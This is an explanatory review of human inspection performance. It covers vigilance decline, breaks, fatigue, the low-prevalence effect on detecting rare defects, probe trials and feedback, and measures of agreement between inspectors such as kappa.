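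Other critics pointed to differences between laboratory and real tasks. Kibler noted in 1965 that laboratory signals were usually weak, brief and simple, whereas people who monitor for a living usually look for several kinds of complex signal and make harder decisions about them. Elliott thought in 1960 that no closely simulated radar task had produced the classic decrement, and that experiments isolated people in a way that military work did not.

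Later studies of aircraft inspection also supported the critics. Drury and colleagues simulated the inspection of aircraft components and did not find the expected decline, according to Sanquist and Harrison (2021) in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*. Embrey's bubble-chamber scanners found more of their target patterns after the first ten minutes, although their sessions lasted only half an hour.

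Motivation can't be the whole explanation, because the wartime radar crews had plenty of it. Some evidence also suggests that performance declines in inspection itself. In 1959, Colquhoun compared two groups on a simulated industrial inspection task and found that short rest pauses improved performance. In 1971, Hoag, Cochran and Oates studied the inspection of metal parts on a production floor. According to Purswell and Hoag, error rates in that study ranged from 5.3 to 12 percent at different times within a two-hour period.

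This is the most direct answer to Smith and Lucaccini, who wrote two years earlier. But Purswell and Hoag don't say how many inspectors took part, or whether the errors were misses or false alarms. They also don't say whether errors rose steadily, so some of the variation could have come from differences between batches of parts.

*Fatigue in aviation inspection* (2007) describes two experiments with similar designs, one with members of the local community under simulated conditions and the other with aviation inspectors in hangars. Participants started at 3 a.m. or 9 a.m. and worked for one or two hours, some with a three-minute break after every 20 minutes of inspection. Only the aviation inspectors showed a vigilance decrement. We would expect the opposite if decrements came from unmotivated volunteers in artificial surroundings.

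### Which tasks make it likely?

The results conflict less when we consider how long a defect stays visible. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. Mackworth's observers had only a moment to notice a double step of the pointer, but an inspector whose attention has drifted can look at a crack again. Inspectors have much less chance to do this when items move past on a conveyor.

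The table collects this and other features that researchers have linked to the decrement.

| Feature of the task | Decrement more likely | Decrement less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Time the defect is visible | A moment | Until the inspector moves on |
| Rate at which items arrive | Fast | Slow |
| What the inspector compares | The item with a remembered standard | Things that are in view together |
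| Appearance of defects | Faint | Conspicuous |
| Frequency of defects | Rare | Common |
| Working conditions | Alone, with little feedback | With company and good feedback |

People can become less sensitive to differences when items arrive quickly and must be compared with a standard held in memory. In experiments by Parasuraman (1979), people listened either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than usual, which required them to remember the usual loudness. Sensitivity fell only when they did the second task at the faster of two speeds, 30 sounds a minute. Inspectors who judge the shade of a coating from memory might therefore do better with a reference sample beside the part, especially on a fast line.

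Complexity is harder to place in the table because the experiments disagree. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline. But when Jerison had people monitor three displays, their performance declined from the first signal. Smith and Lucaccini's claim that complexity protects industrial inspectors is therefore uncertain. People in Adams's experiments also missed many signals, even though their performance declined little or not at all.

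Practice can help too. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people over several hundred trials until they could spot certain targets almost automatically, and their detection of those targets then stayed stable throughout the session.

### When do breaks pay for themselves?

Purswell and Hoag calculated whether frequent breaks are worth the lost time, using an example based on data from a real factory. An inspector checks 12 parts a minute. The inspector finds 85 percent of defects in the first half-hour after starting work or returning from a break, and 60 percent after that. The traditional schedule has two ten-minute breaks, plus lunch and time to wash up. The new schedule replaces the ten-minute breaks with a five-minute break after every half-hour of work.

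| | Traditional schedule | Frequent breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total inspection time | 450 minutes | 395 minutes |
| Time at 85% detection | 120 minutes | 395 minutes |
| Time at 60% detection | 330 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Lots inspected per day | 14.5 | 16.2 |

This factory inspects a sample from each lot, and the sample has to be larger when detection is worse: 293 parts at 85 percent detection and 415 at 60 percent. The number of lots inspected is therefore proportional to inspection time multiplied by the detection rate. If *x* is the detection rate after the first half-hour, the two schedules are equally productive when

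395 × 0.85 = 120 × 0.85 + 330*x*,

which makes *x* about 71 percent. Frequent breaks increase output if later detection would fall below that level, and reduce it otherwise.

By this test, the decline Mackworth measured was too small to justify the new schedule. If all the errors he recorded were misses, detection was about 84 percent in the first half-hour and averaged 73 percent afterwards. That average would be above the break-even point of 70 percent, and inspectors on the traditional schedule would get through about 3 percent more lots.

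The calculation also assumes that five minutes is enough for a full recovery. Purswell and Hoag credit this finding to Mackworth and add that inspectors don't have to rest during the break, because any activity that relieves the demands of inspection seems to work. But *The vigilance decrement* describes the break in Mackworth's research as half an hour long. If a shorter break is enough and inspectors can do other useful work during it, they lose much less working time to frequent breaks than the example suggests.

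A factory that inspects every part also has to consider false alarms, which the example leaves out. Suppose that 1 percent of parts are defective and that a fresh inspector rejects 5 percent of good ones. If detection falls from 85 to 60 percent only because the inspector becomes less willing to reject parts, the false-alarm rate also falls, to about 0.8 percent. Frequent breaks would then increase the defects caught from 36 to 40 a day, but they would also increase the good parts rejected from about 101 to 235.

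Breaks look much better if the inspector loses sensitivity but keeps rejecting 5 percent of good parts. They would still raise the number of defects caught from 36 to 40, but the number of good parts rejected would fall from 267 to 235 because the inspector checks fewer parts. In both cases, someone else would have to inspect the 660 parts a day that this inspector no longer has time for. A factory should therefore measure both false alarms and misses throughout a shift before it changes the schedule.

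See and colleagues cite a recommendation to limit continuous inspection to two hours. If the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, a two-hour limit would come too late to prevent most of it.

### Sleep loss, night work and tired eyes

Lack of sleep can impair inspectors from the start of a shift, even if they have just had a break. *Effects of night work, sleep loss and time on task* examined these three factors separately in a simulation of luggage screening. Night work made people less able to tell threats from harmless objects and increased their false alarms. Working by day after losing sleep also made them less accurate, and they found fewer threats. Time on task affected their response speed and their willingness to report a threat, but not their accuracy. The participants were not professional screeners, but the results suggest that breaks during a shift cannot make up for lost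 sleep.

Long periods without sleep can make people much worse at detecting targets. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a simulated radar task in which detection fell from 100 to 70 percent as time awake increased from 6 to 66 hours. In another study, people who had been awake for 40 hours recovered their performance after four hours of sleep, and those awake for 64 hours recovered after eight.

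Studies of radiologists come closer to ordinary inspection. Sanquist and Harrison cite a finding by Krupinski and colleagues that radiologists became less accurate after a day of reading images. In a later study, radiologists reported fewer real abnormalities and fewer false ones as they tired, which suggests they became stricter about what they reported. A study by Hanna and colleagues found that after a night shift, radiologists took longer to look directly at an abnormality and were less likely to detect it.

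Reading images all day may strain an inspector's eyes as well as their attention, so a drop in accuracy by the end of the day doesn't show which is responsible. The remedies could differ, since better lighting or magnification may help an inspector with sore eyes but would do little for one who is short of sleep.

Much of the recent research on sleep loss uses the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people respond as quickly as they can to a timer. *The vigilance decrement* counts 885 publications mentioning the test in the decade to December 2024. Researchers often count the responses that take at least half a second. The test can reveal the effects of lost sleep in as little as three minutes, but a factory can't use slow responses to a timer to work out how many more defects a tired inspector will miss.

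Accident statistics have a similar limitation. Folkard and Tucker (2003) combined industrial studies and estimated that safety risks were 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and increased over successive nights. Within a night shift, though, the risk was highest in the second hour and then fell, whereas tiredness alone should have made it rise towards morning.

*Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) recommends scheduling shifts to avoid fatigue at nuclear plants, where examiners use ultrasound to look for cracks. In 2012, analysts at the Shearon Harris plant missed a 0.26-inch flaw that a later review found in the same recorded data. A special inspection report listed long hours as a possible cause, along with noise, distraction and cramped conditions. But the plant's own investigators concluded that the flaw was difficult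 to detect, so even well-rested analysts might have missed it.

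## Why are rare defects missed more often?

When defects become rarer, inspectors usually catch a smaller share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it means that inspectors' hit rate can fall when a factory improves its production. The main cause seems to be that people need more evidence before reporting something they rarely see, which also reduces false alarms. In many tasks, they also stop searching sooner.

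### Defect rates in the factory

Embrey describes an experiment, reported by Harris in 1968, in which four groups of inspectors did the same scanning task with different defect rates. The groups with rarer defects found a smaller share of them. In 1975 Baker and Schuck calculated d′ from Harris's data, found no significant differences between the groups, and concluded that Harris was wrong and that accuracy had not changed.

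Both could be right, because they meant different things by accuracy. Harris counted the share of defects caught, while Baker and Schuck measured sensitivity.

Embrey slightly preferred Harris's conclusion, because Baker and Schuck had assumed without checking that the evidence from good and defective items varied equally. If defective items vary more, as they did in Embrey's bubble-chamber photographs, the usual formula for sensitivity (d′) gives a higher value as the cut-off gets stricter. This increase could have hidden a real loss of sensitivity in the groups with rare defects.

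The hit rate can fall a long way even when sensitivity stays the same. In the table, the imaginary inspector with a d′ of 2.49 uses the best cut-off for each defect rate, first when a miss is as bad as a false alarm and then when it is 99 times as bad.

| Defect rate | Defects caught, equal costs | Good items rejected, equal costs | Defects caught, miss 99 times as costly | Good items rejected, miss 99 times as costly |
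|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 11% | 99.9% | 73% |
| 20% | 75% | 4% | 99% | 52% |
| 10% | 64% | 2% | 99% | 39% |
| 1% | 27% | 0.1% | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 6% | under 0.01% | 62% | 1.5% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the hit rate falls from 89 percent when half of the items are defective to 27 percent when 1 percent are. In a batch of 10,000 items with 100 defective ones, an inspector using the strict cut-off would miss 73 defective items and raise about 10 false alarms. With the cut-off that suited a defect rate of 50 percent, the inspector would miss only 11 but raise about 1,055 false alarms.

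Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An inspector who still catches only 27 percent of defects at a defect rate of 1 percent has adjusted to how rare defects are but ignored how bad a miss is. Even an inspector who accounts for both will miss a larger share of defects as they become rarer. If the defect rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the best hit rate drops from 89 percent to 62 percent. Keeping it at 89 percent makes sense only if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

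Better production still reduces escapes, but by a smaller proportion than it reduces defects. With equal costs, lowering the defect rate tenfold, from 10 to 1 percent, would reduce escapes only about fivefold, from 358 to 73 per 10,000 items.

The effect also distorts tests of inspectors, because planting defective parts raises the defect rate. Purswell and Hoag's method could raise it from 1 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. If missing a defect and rejecting a good part were equally harmful, an inspector who fully adjusted to the defect rate would catch 75 percent of defects during a test with a 20 percent rate, but only 27 percent on an ordinary shift.

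Experiments with factory products have given mixed results. Fox and Haslegrave (1969) studied screw inspection in an industrial setting. When the screws were stationary, the chance of detecting a faulty one rose linearly with the defect rate. When they moved past on a conveyor at 52 feet a minute, the defect rate made no significant difference. Embrey suspected that the conveyor's speed had masked the effect. Another possibility is that people inspecting stationary screws could stop looking sooner when faults were rare, while the conveyor gave everyone the same viewing time.

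But Sosnowy's simulated inspection of ball bearings (1967) found the opposite, and the effect appeared only at a very fast pace of 240 items a minute. Embrey knew of that study only second-hand and could not check how it measured accuracy.

### How do inspectors learn the defect rate?

Inspectors can adjust to the defect rate only if they have some idea what it is. In a 1972 study by Sims, people inspecting printed circuit boards generally judged the quality of the incoming boards accurately, but they varied considerably in how well they adjusted when the defect rate changed.

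Twelve weeks into Drury and Addison's study of a glassworks, the factory moved the examiners who checked the inspectors' work, so the inspectors learned their results much sooner. Before the move, the inspectors' cut-offs did not vary with the defect rate as the formula for the best cut-off predicts, but afterwards they did.

Quicker feedback may have shown the inspectors how common faults were. But Drury and Addison also suggested that inspectors were trying to keep the share of faulty glass among the items they passed constant, because the factory judged them partly on that share. That target alone would lead inspectors to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. If 10 percent of items are faulty and an inspector catches 90 percent of those, about 1 percent of the items that pass will be faulty. If only 2 percent of items are faulty, the inspector can catch just half of those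 and still pass about 1 percent faulty items.

Embrey ran two laboratory experiments on how people adjust to the defect rate. In the first, half of the items were defective in one condition and a tenth in the other. Only people who had feedback on their answers became significantly more reluctant to call an item defective when defects were rare. Those without feedback knew there would be fewer defects, but not how many fewer.

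In the second experiment, the share of defective items fell from a half to a fifth partway through a session. A warning mattered more than feedback. People who had a warning adjusted significantly, with or without feedback, while people with full feedback but no warning didn't. Those with a warning but no feedback kept getting stricter about what they called a defect until the end of the session. Embrey's explanation is that stricter people find fewer defects, conclude that defects are even rarer than they are, and become stricter still.

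A sudden rise in the defect rate would be more dangerous for a factory than a sudden fall. Suppose a faulty machine raises the rate from 1 to 10 percent, but the imaginary inspector keeps the equal-cost cut-off for 1 percent. The inspector would miss 726 of the 1,000 defects in the next 10,000 items, about twice as many as with the equal-cost cut-off for 10 percent. Embrey's second experiment tested only a fall and had few participants, but it suggests that production staff should tell inspectors when a machine has gone wrong instead of leaving them to work it out from the items.

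### Evidence from laboratories and hospitals

Many more psychologists began studying the effect after 2005, when Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task designed to resemble baggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that misses rose from 7 to 30 percent as the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

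Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a study in which radiologists read 100 mammograms in a laboratory, half of them from women with cancer. The researchers also slipped the same 100 cases into the hospital's normal workload over many months. Cancer is much rarer in that setting, since only about three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have it. In their normal work, the radiologists missed about 30 percent of the test cancers, more than twice the share they missed in the laboratory, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms.

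The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that every case was part of a test, and they didn't have a day's patients to get through. Some of the extra misses may therefore have come from ordinary working conditions. Wolfe suggests that rarity could account for perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening, but this study can't show how much of the difference rarity caused. Studies of people who read cervical smears and of newly trained airport screeners found similar effects.

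In 2026, Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a low target rate (1 to 30 percent) and a medium one (40 to 60 percent). On average, people's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter at the low rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity did not differ significantly and was an estimated 0.13 standard deviations higher at the medium rate (interval −0.11 to 0.37). The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how much their criterion shifted.

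The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons, because the rest lacked enough data. Most of the low rates were between 2 and 5 percent, so the results may not apply to a production line where one item in 10,000 is faulty.

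Feedback after every answer made the shift larger by 0.97 standard deviations, but the size of the increase is very uncertain (interval 0.08 to 1.86). Summaries at the end of each block of trials had no reliable effect, though all six estimates came from one publication. The result for immediate feedback fits Embrey's first experiment. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn not to expect one.

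The effect can disappear without feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues in which novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. Both groups became significantly more reluctant to call a cell cancerous when cancerous cells were rare, but only when they had feedback.

In some sorting tasks where people judge items one at a time on a continuous scale without feedback, they even start to include milder examples in a category as clear ones become scarce. An inspector who did this with scratches would reject items for fainter and fainter marks as the product improved, and false alarms would become a problem.

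Inspectors seldom find out immediately whether a verdict was right, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate how much rarity increases misses in factories. But the radiologists also had little feedback in their normal work, and they still missed more cancers there. Years of practice had probably taught them how rare cancer is.

### Stricter judgement, shorter search or a wandering mind?

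The measured criterion rises when people judge what they see more strictly, but it also rises when their search fails, for example because they stopped too soon. A higher criterion alone therefore does not prove stricter judgment.

Inspectors can be sensible to stop sooner when defects are rare, because each extra second of searching is less likely to find one. For the simple circuit board in the earlier example, a defect rate of 10 percent instead of 1 percent would raise the best time to stop from 8.4 to 17.6 seconds and the hit rate from 79 to 89 percent.

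People often stop searching sooner when targets are rare. In ordinary visual search experiments, they say "no target" faster. Eye-tracking studies have found that they also examine fewer objects and are less likely to look directly at the target. Even when they look at a rare target, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would a common one.

Stopping early is probably not the whole explanation, because several attempts to solve the problem by making people search for longer have failed. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), researchers delayed people's answers, split displays in half, and used an eye tracker to show people which areas they had not yet looked at. The eye-tracker feedback did not even make the searches more thorough.

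*No stone unturned* (Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed rare targets more often even in a task where they did not stop searching sooner. Participants rotated virtual cubes on a screen, looking for a T on one face when all the other faces had an L. Each trial had four cubes in one experiment and eight in another. A T appeared in 10 percent of trials for some participants and 50 percent for others.

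In an experiment where people turned cubes to look for a T, they missed a larger share of the Ts when Ts were rare. However, on trials without a T, they searched for just as long, turned the cubes at the same speed and revealed about 95 percent of the faces, whether Ts were rare or common. In the group with rare Ts, the T had been visible in about 92 percent of the misses. An inspector who turns a part over to check every side could likewise miss a rare crack that was in view.

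These results suggest failures of recognition or judgement, but a face counted as revealed if it was on the screen for a quarter of a second, and nobody tracked where participants were looking. The effect was also weaker than usual, possibly because participants had no feedback during the main trials. Each participant in the group with rare targets saw only about 12 of them.

Saying "no" hundreds of times may also become a habit. In Embrey's first experiment, people made false alarms faster when defects were rare, although signal detection theory predicts they would be slower. Embrey thought that people had become used to accepting good items quickly, which sped up their other answers too.

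Some misses may be slips that people notice a moment too late. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites work by Fleck and Mitroff in which rarity had less effect on misses when people could correct their last answer. A factory could let inspectors take back the last item too. But slips can't explain the whole effect, because Hout and colleagues found that people still had more trouble with rare targets when slips were very unlikely and ending the search early was impossible.

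*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) proposes another explanation, that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls. A T appeared on 10 percent of trials for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the 1,420 trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In several statistical comparisons, mind wandering predicted misses so well that adding the target rate improved the prediction little or not at all.

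Dewis and colleagues think that the rarity of targets probably causes many of the misses by making people's minds wander, and also has some direct effect.

Even this is hard to accept, because the group with rare targets reported more mind wandering on trials that had a target, but not clearly more on trials without one. If long runs without a target made people daydream, the difference should have appeared on both kinds of trial, since nobody knew in advance which trials had a target. Perhaps finding the target made people more likely to say that they had been concentrating. Missing more targets would then lead to more reports of mind wandering, even if people daydreamed no more than usual.

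Mind wandering also made people slower when there was no target, whereas they were faster when targets were rare. Mind wandering may add to the misses, but it can't explain why people stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

### Making rare defects seem common

Wilkinson suggested in 1964 that adding artificial signals to a watching task would help people detect the real ones. Embrey thought this could work in inspection if the factory could easily separate the artificial defects from the real ones afterwards and false alarms were not expensive.

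Wolfe and colleagues later interrupted a long search for rare targets, done without feedback, with a short burst of frequent targets with feedback. People became more willing to report targets, and remained so after the burst. This willingness usually brings more false alarms, so the burst is most useful where a false alarm does much less harm than a miss.

Becker and colleagues compared a burst with "probe trials", which are known targets scattered among the ordinary trials. They had 102 students search for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary trials, 10 percent of which contained a T. Each student did this once without extra trials and once with 50 extra trials that had feedback. For some students, the extra trials came as a burst halfway through, and half of those trials contained a T. For the others, the extra trials were probes, all of which contained a T. Both methods raised the hit rate on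 the ordinary trials by similar amounts, and false-alarm rates stayed below 2.2 percent.

A later experiment used an eye tracker and two kinds of target, T and O. Probes raised the hit rate from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, with no significant change in false alarms. The share of targets missed because people never looked at them fell from 17.8 to 12.5 percent. People looked first at items that resembled the target that was more common in the probes, but they did not examine more items before giving up.

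The main weakness of planting defects as probes is that it may only help people find the kind of defect planted. In another experiment, people searched for two letters, but all the probes contained the same one. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. Planting scratched parts on a production line might therefore not help inspectors find cracks.

Probes also have to be frequent. In the first experiment, the probes raised the share of trials with a target from 10 to 25 percent. To reach 25 percent on a line where 1 percent of items are defective, a factory would have to plant 320 defects for every 1,000 ordinary items. It might also see more false alarms than Becker and colleagues did. People rarely mistake an L for a T once they look at it, but a harmless mark can look very much like a crack.

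Airports already use a similar method called threat image projection. Software adds a fictitious weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted it. Because the system's performance data are classified, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the improvement comes from the added images.

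### False feedback, motivation and rewards

Telling people that they miss a lot of targets is easier than planting defects. Kunar and colleagues tested this and other ways to motivate people, with 20 people in each condition. Participants had no medical training, and 4 percent of the images they searched had a target. After each block, participants in the false feedback conditions read that they were missing about 40 percent of cancers, while most people missed 20 percent.

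| What participants received | Images | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False feedback about misses | Mammograms | Fewer | More |
| False feedback about misses and false alarms | Mammograms | No clear change | More |
| A pledge to search carefully, which they signed | Letters | Fewer | No clear change |
| The same pledge | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change |
| A text stressing that good searching could save lives | Mammograms | Fewer | No clear change |

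False feedback about misses did not significantly change d′, so it seems to have worked by making people more willing to report cancer. They also took longer before saying that an image was clear. Adding false feedback about false alarms might have been expected to reduce them, but they stayed high, and misses no longer fell clearly. A factory that tried this would also be lying to its inspectors, who might stop believing its feedback once they found out.

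The text about saving lives gave a better result, but professional inspectors may already know why their work matters. That could also explain why the pledge helped with meaningless letters but not with mammograms.

Rewarding people more for finding rare targets has had mixed results. Earlier studies of rewards contradicted one another. In later experiments by Hadjipanayi and colleagues, people searched under a time limit for three targets that appeared at different rates. They found the rarer targets faster and missed fewer of them when those targets earned larger rewards than when all targets earned the same. However, how often a target appeared still mattered more than its reward.

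Rewarding inspectors only for the defects they find would also encourage them to reject anything doubtful. A factory would need to penalise false alarms in proportion to what they cost. In an experiment by Schwark and colleagues, participants earned points for correct answers and lost points for wrong ones, but they still raised more false alarms when they were falsely told that they had missed targets.

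Taylor and colleagues eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. People often picked the target when there was one, but they also had to pick an item when there wasn't, which amounts to a false alarm on every display without a target. Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to fix this by also asking whether the chosen item really was a target, and the effect came back.

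## Do inspectors agree with each other and with themselves?

Inspectors often disagree about the same item, and an inspector may accept an item one week and reject it the next. In *Assessment of Aircraft Engine Blade Inspection Performance Using Attribute Agreement Analysis* (2022), Aust and Pons had 50 people from the industry judge photographs of engine blades twice. On average, they contradicted themselves on about one blade in six.

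When an inspector gives two different verdicts on the same item, one of them must be wrong. If this happens on 20 percent of items, at least 10 percent of the inspector's verdicts are wrong, and more if they misjudge some items both times.

### How an agreement study works

Factories measure consistency with an attribute agreement study, which usually goes like this:

1. An expert chooses a set of items, including some borderline ones, and establishes which are defective.
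2. Several inspectors judge every item in random order, without seeing anyone else's verdicts.
3. Some time later, they judge the same items again in a new order, without seeing their earlier verdicts.
4. The factory compares the verdicts with one another and with the expert's.

In Minitab's *Example of Attribute Agreement Analysis*, a guide to a statistics program, four people each rate 50 fabric samples twice. Repeatability is the share of items on which an inspector gives the same verdict every time. Reproducibility is the share on which all the inspectors give the same verdict every time. Agreement with the standard is the share on which an inspector gives the correct verdict every time.

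The choice of test items has a large effect on how consistent inspectors appear. *A New Attribute Agreement Analysis Approach for Long-Length Products* (Karaçizmeli, 2025) describes a windscreen factory that tested its inspectors on 20 parts, half of them borderline, meaning only just good or only just defective. An inspector who repeats 98 percent of verdicts on clear items and 70 percent on borderline ones would have a repeatability of 84 percent on such a set, but 95 percent on a set where only a tenth of the items were borderline.

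Aust and Pons rated agreement above 90 percent as excellent, 80 to 90 percent as acceptable, and anything lower as unacceptable, which is typical of industrial guidance. They also allowed an inspector to miss up to 5 percent of defective blades and reject up to 25 percent of good ones. According to Knop, the usual method in the car industry combines the miss and false-alarm rates with overall effectiveness and a statistic called kappa.

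These limits are mostly conventions. The stricter limit for misses makes sense for engine blades, where a miss can cause an accident. But the 80 and 90 percent limits don't depend on how common defects are, how serious the consequences of errors are or how many people took part.

Reproducibility falls sharply as more inspectors are compared. In the blade study, two inspectors agreed on 65 percent of blades, five agreed on 31 percent, and all 50 agreed on 15 percent. Even if 50 inspectors were each right both times on 95 percent of blades, and their errors were independent, they would all agree on only about 8 percent.

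Small test sets also make it hard to tell whether an inspector meets a limit. In the blade study, an inspector who repeated 24 of 26 verdicts scored 92 percent, which counts as excellent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 75 to 99 percent.

### Engine blades and a roll of fabric

Aust and Pons showed each photograph twice in random order, which gave 2,600 verdicts. Eight of the 26 blades were defective.

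In Karaçizmeli's study at a fabric factory, a specialist divided a 50-metre length of cloth into 20 regions and found defects in 13 of them. One operator from each of the three shifts inspected the cloth twice, a week apart. None knew the purpose of the test or that they would see the same cloth again.

| | Engine blades | Fabric |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 50 | 3 |
| Items (defective) | 26 (8) | 20 (13) |
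| Average repeatability | 82.5% | 85% |
| Range of repeatability | 50–100% | 75–95% |
| Average agreement with the standard | 67.7% | 77% |
| Range of agreement with the standard | 38–88% | 65–90% |
| All inspectors gave the same verdict both times | 15% | 45% |

Across both rounds, the fabric operators rejected 83 percent of the defective regions and 14 percent of the good ones. The most senior operator was the most consistent, and the newest was the least consistent. But in one region, the newest operator found the defect both times and the most senior operator missed it both times.

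All three fabric operators found five of the defects both times, and all 12 airline inspectors reported the broken frame on the FAA's Boeing 737. The conclusion in See's review of the inspection literature that no defect is detected by all inspectors is therefore too strong.

The blade inspectors' average score for agreement with the standard was lower than that of someone who accepted every blade without looking. That person would be perfectly consistent and right about 18 of the 26 blades, or 69 percent. One participant came close to this, repeating 25 of their 26 verdicts but accepting seven of the eight defective blades both times.

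Aust and Pons concluded that 20 of the 50 inspectors had acceptable rates of misses and false alarms. However, their results for each inspector count a miss only if the inspector accepted a defective blade both times, so a defect caught once and missed once doesn't count against the inspector. The 20 seem to include two people who contradicted themselves, one on 12 of the 26 blades and the other on 13. On a real engine, a blade might be inspected only once, and that might be the time the inspector misses the defect.

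The photographs may have made all of these results worse. IBM's inspectors made more errors with slides than with real chips, and an inspector can tilt a real blade or feel its edge.

### How much agreement is luck?

Two inspectors who reject items at random will still agree on some of them. Quality Magazine warns that a high percentage of agreement can hide an unreliable inspection. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

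kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts, and Fleiss's kappa can compare more than two.

For example, two inspectors each examine 100 items and reject 10, and six of the rejected items are the same. They both accept 86 items, so they agree on 92. If each had rejected 10 percent at random, they would both reject 1 percent of items and both accept 81 percent, so chance agreement is 82 percent. Kappa is therefore

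(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56.

If each inspector instead rejects 50 items and they again agree on 92, chance agreement is only 50 percent and kappa is 0.84. Each inspector then rejects 92 percent of the items that the other rejects, compared with 60 percent in the first case. Kappa can be fairly high even when agreement is lower. *Attribute Gauge Analysis* (Trindade, 2022) gives an invented example in which two inspectors agree on 86 of 100 parts and kappa is 0.72, because they reject about half.

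When defects are rare, the percentage of agreement is a poor measure of whether inspectors reject the same items. If two inspectors each reject 10 items out of 1,000 and have no rejects in common, they still agree on 98 percent of the items, although their kappa is about −0.01.

But a low kappa doesn't always mean the inspectors are less skilled. The table shows two inspectors who each reject 80 percent of defective items and 2 percent of good ones, and whose errors are independent.

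| Defect rate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 93% | 0.62 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.22 |

The inspectors are equally skilled in every row. At a defect rate of 1 percent, most of the items they reject are good, and the two inspectors usually reject different good items. Each inspector rejects only about a quarter of the items the other rejects. A factory that tests its inspectors on a set of parts where half are defective will therefore get a much higher kappa than it would on its own production line.

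On a widely used scale, a kappa above 0.80 is "almost perfect", 0.60 to 0.80 is "substantial" and 0.40 to 0.60 is "moderate". Landis and Koch, who proposed the scale in a 1977 paper, admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. The fabric operators' kappa was 0.66, which is substantial on this scale but below the 0.70 that Karaçizmeli treats as adequate. It was also statistically significant, but that shows only that the operators did better than chance, which is a low bar for professional inspectors.

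None of the 50 blade inspectors had a kappa above 0.80 when compared with the standard. Twelve did when compared with their own earlier verdicts, and six had a kappa of zero or less.

Disagreement about a few items can determine whether an entire lot passes inspection. *Acceptance Sampling with Multiple Inspectors* (Franceschini, Maisano and Mastrogiacomo, 2025) describes a small Italian maker of luxury clothes that has several inspectors independently check the same sample of garments. Suppose three inspectors check 10 garments and each rejects a different one. If the lot passes with no more than one defective garment, each inspector alone would pass it. The lot would also pass if a garment needed two rejections to count as defective, but if one rejection were enough, three garments would count as defective and the lot would fail.

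Franceschini and colleagues suggest using the statistician Kilem Gwet's version of kappa to warn of such cases. Gwet's formula assumes less agreement by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. For the 10 garments it gives about 0.76, while Fleiss's kappa is −0.11. The inspectors did not agree on a single reject, so Gwet's version could fail to warn the factory when it needs a warning. It would be safer to look at the rejected garments as well.

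### Different instructions and drifting standards

Inspectors can disagree because they apply different rules. Embrey describes a 1942 report by Raphael in which some fabric inspectors rejected 53 percent of the fabric, while others in the same group rejected only 13 percent. The specification allowed a 3-millimetre tolerance, but nobody had told some of the inspectors about it.

If two of these inspectors had judged the same 100 pieces, they could have agreed on at most 60, with a kappa of at most 0.23. Better eyesight or lighting would not have eliminated the disagreement, and might have increased it by helping the stricter inspectors find more deviations under 3 millimetres.

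Even inspectors who start with the same instructions can come to apply different standards. Thomas wrote in 1962 that people's perceptual judgements tend to change over time, and recommended giving inspectors clear examples of good and defective products. In 1958, McKenzie had discussed weekly "calibration meetings" as a way to make inspectors' standards consistent again.

Some changes in inspectors' standards come from other people in the factory. At a hosiery factory, inspectors sent faulty items back to workmates for mending. The menders earned much more for defects that the inspectors classified as mendable than for rejects, and the standards were vague, so the inspectors classified almost everything as mendable. In a case studied by Thomas and Seaborne, a sales manager often asked an inspector to be stricter or more lenient about certain faults, depending on the market. These requests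 may have been sensible, but they would have made the inspector's verdicts look inconsistent from month to month.

An agreement study with a week between rounds will probably miss slow drift. It can also miss drift that affects everyone equally, because the inspectors will still agree. To detect either kind, the factory would have to retest the inspectors on the same items months later and compare their verdicts with a fixed standard.

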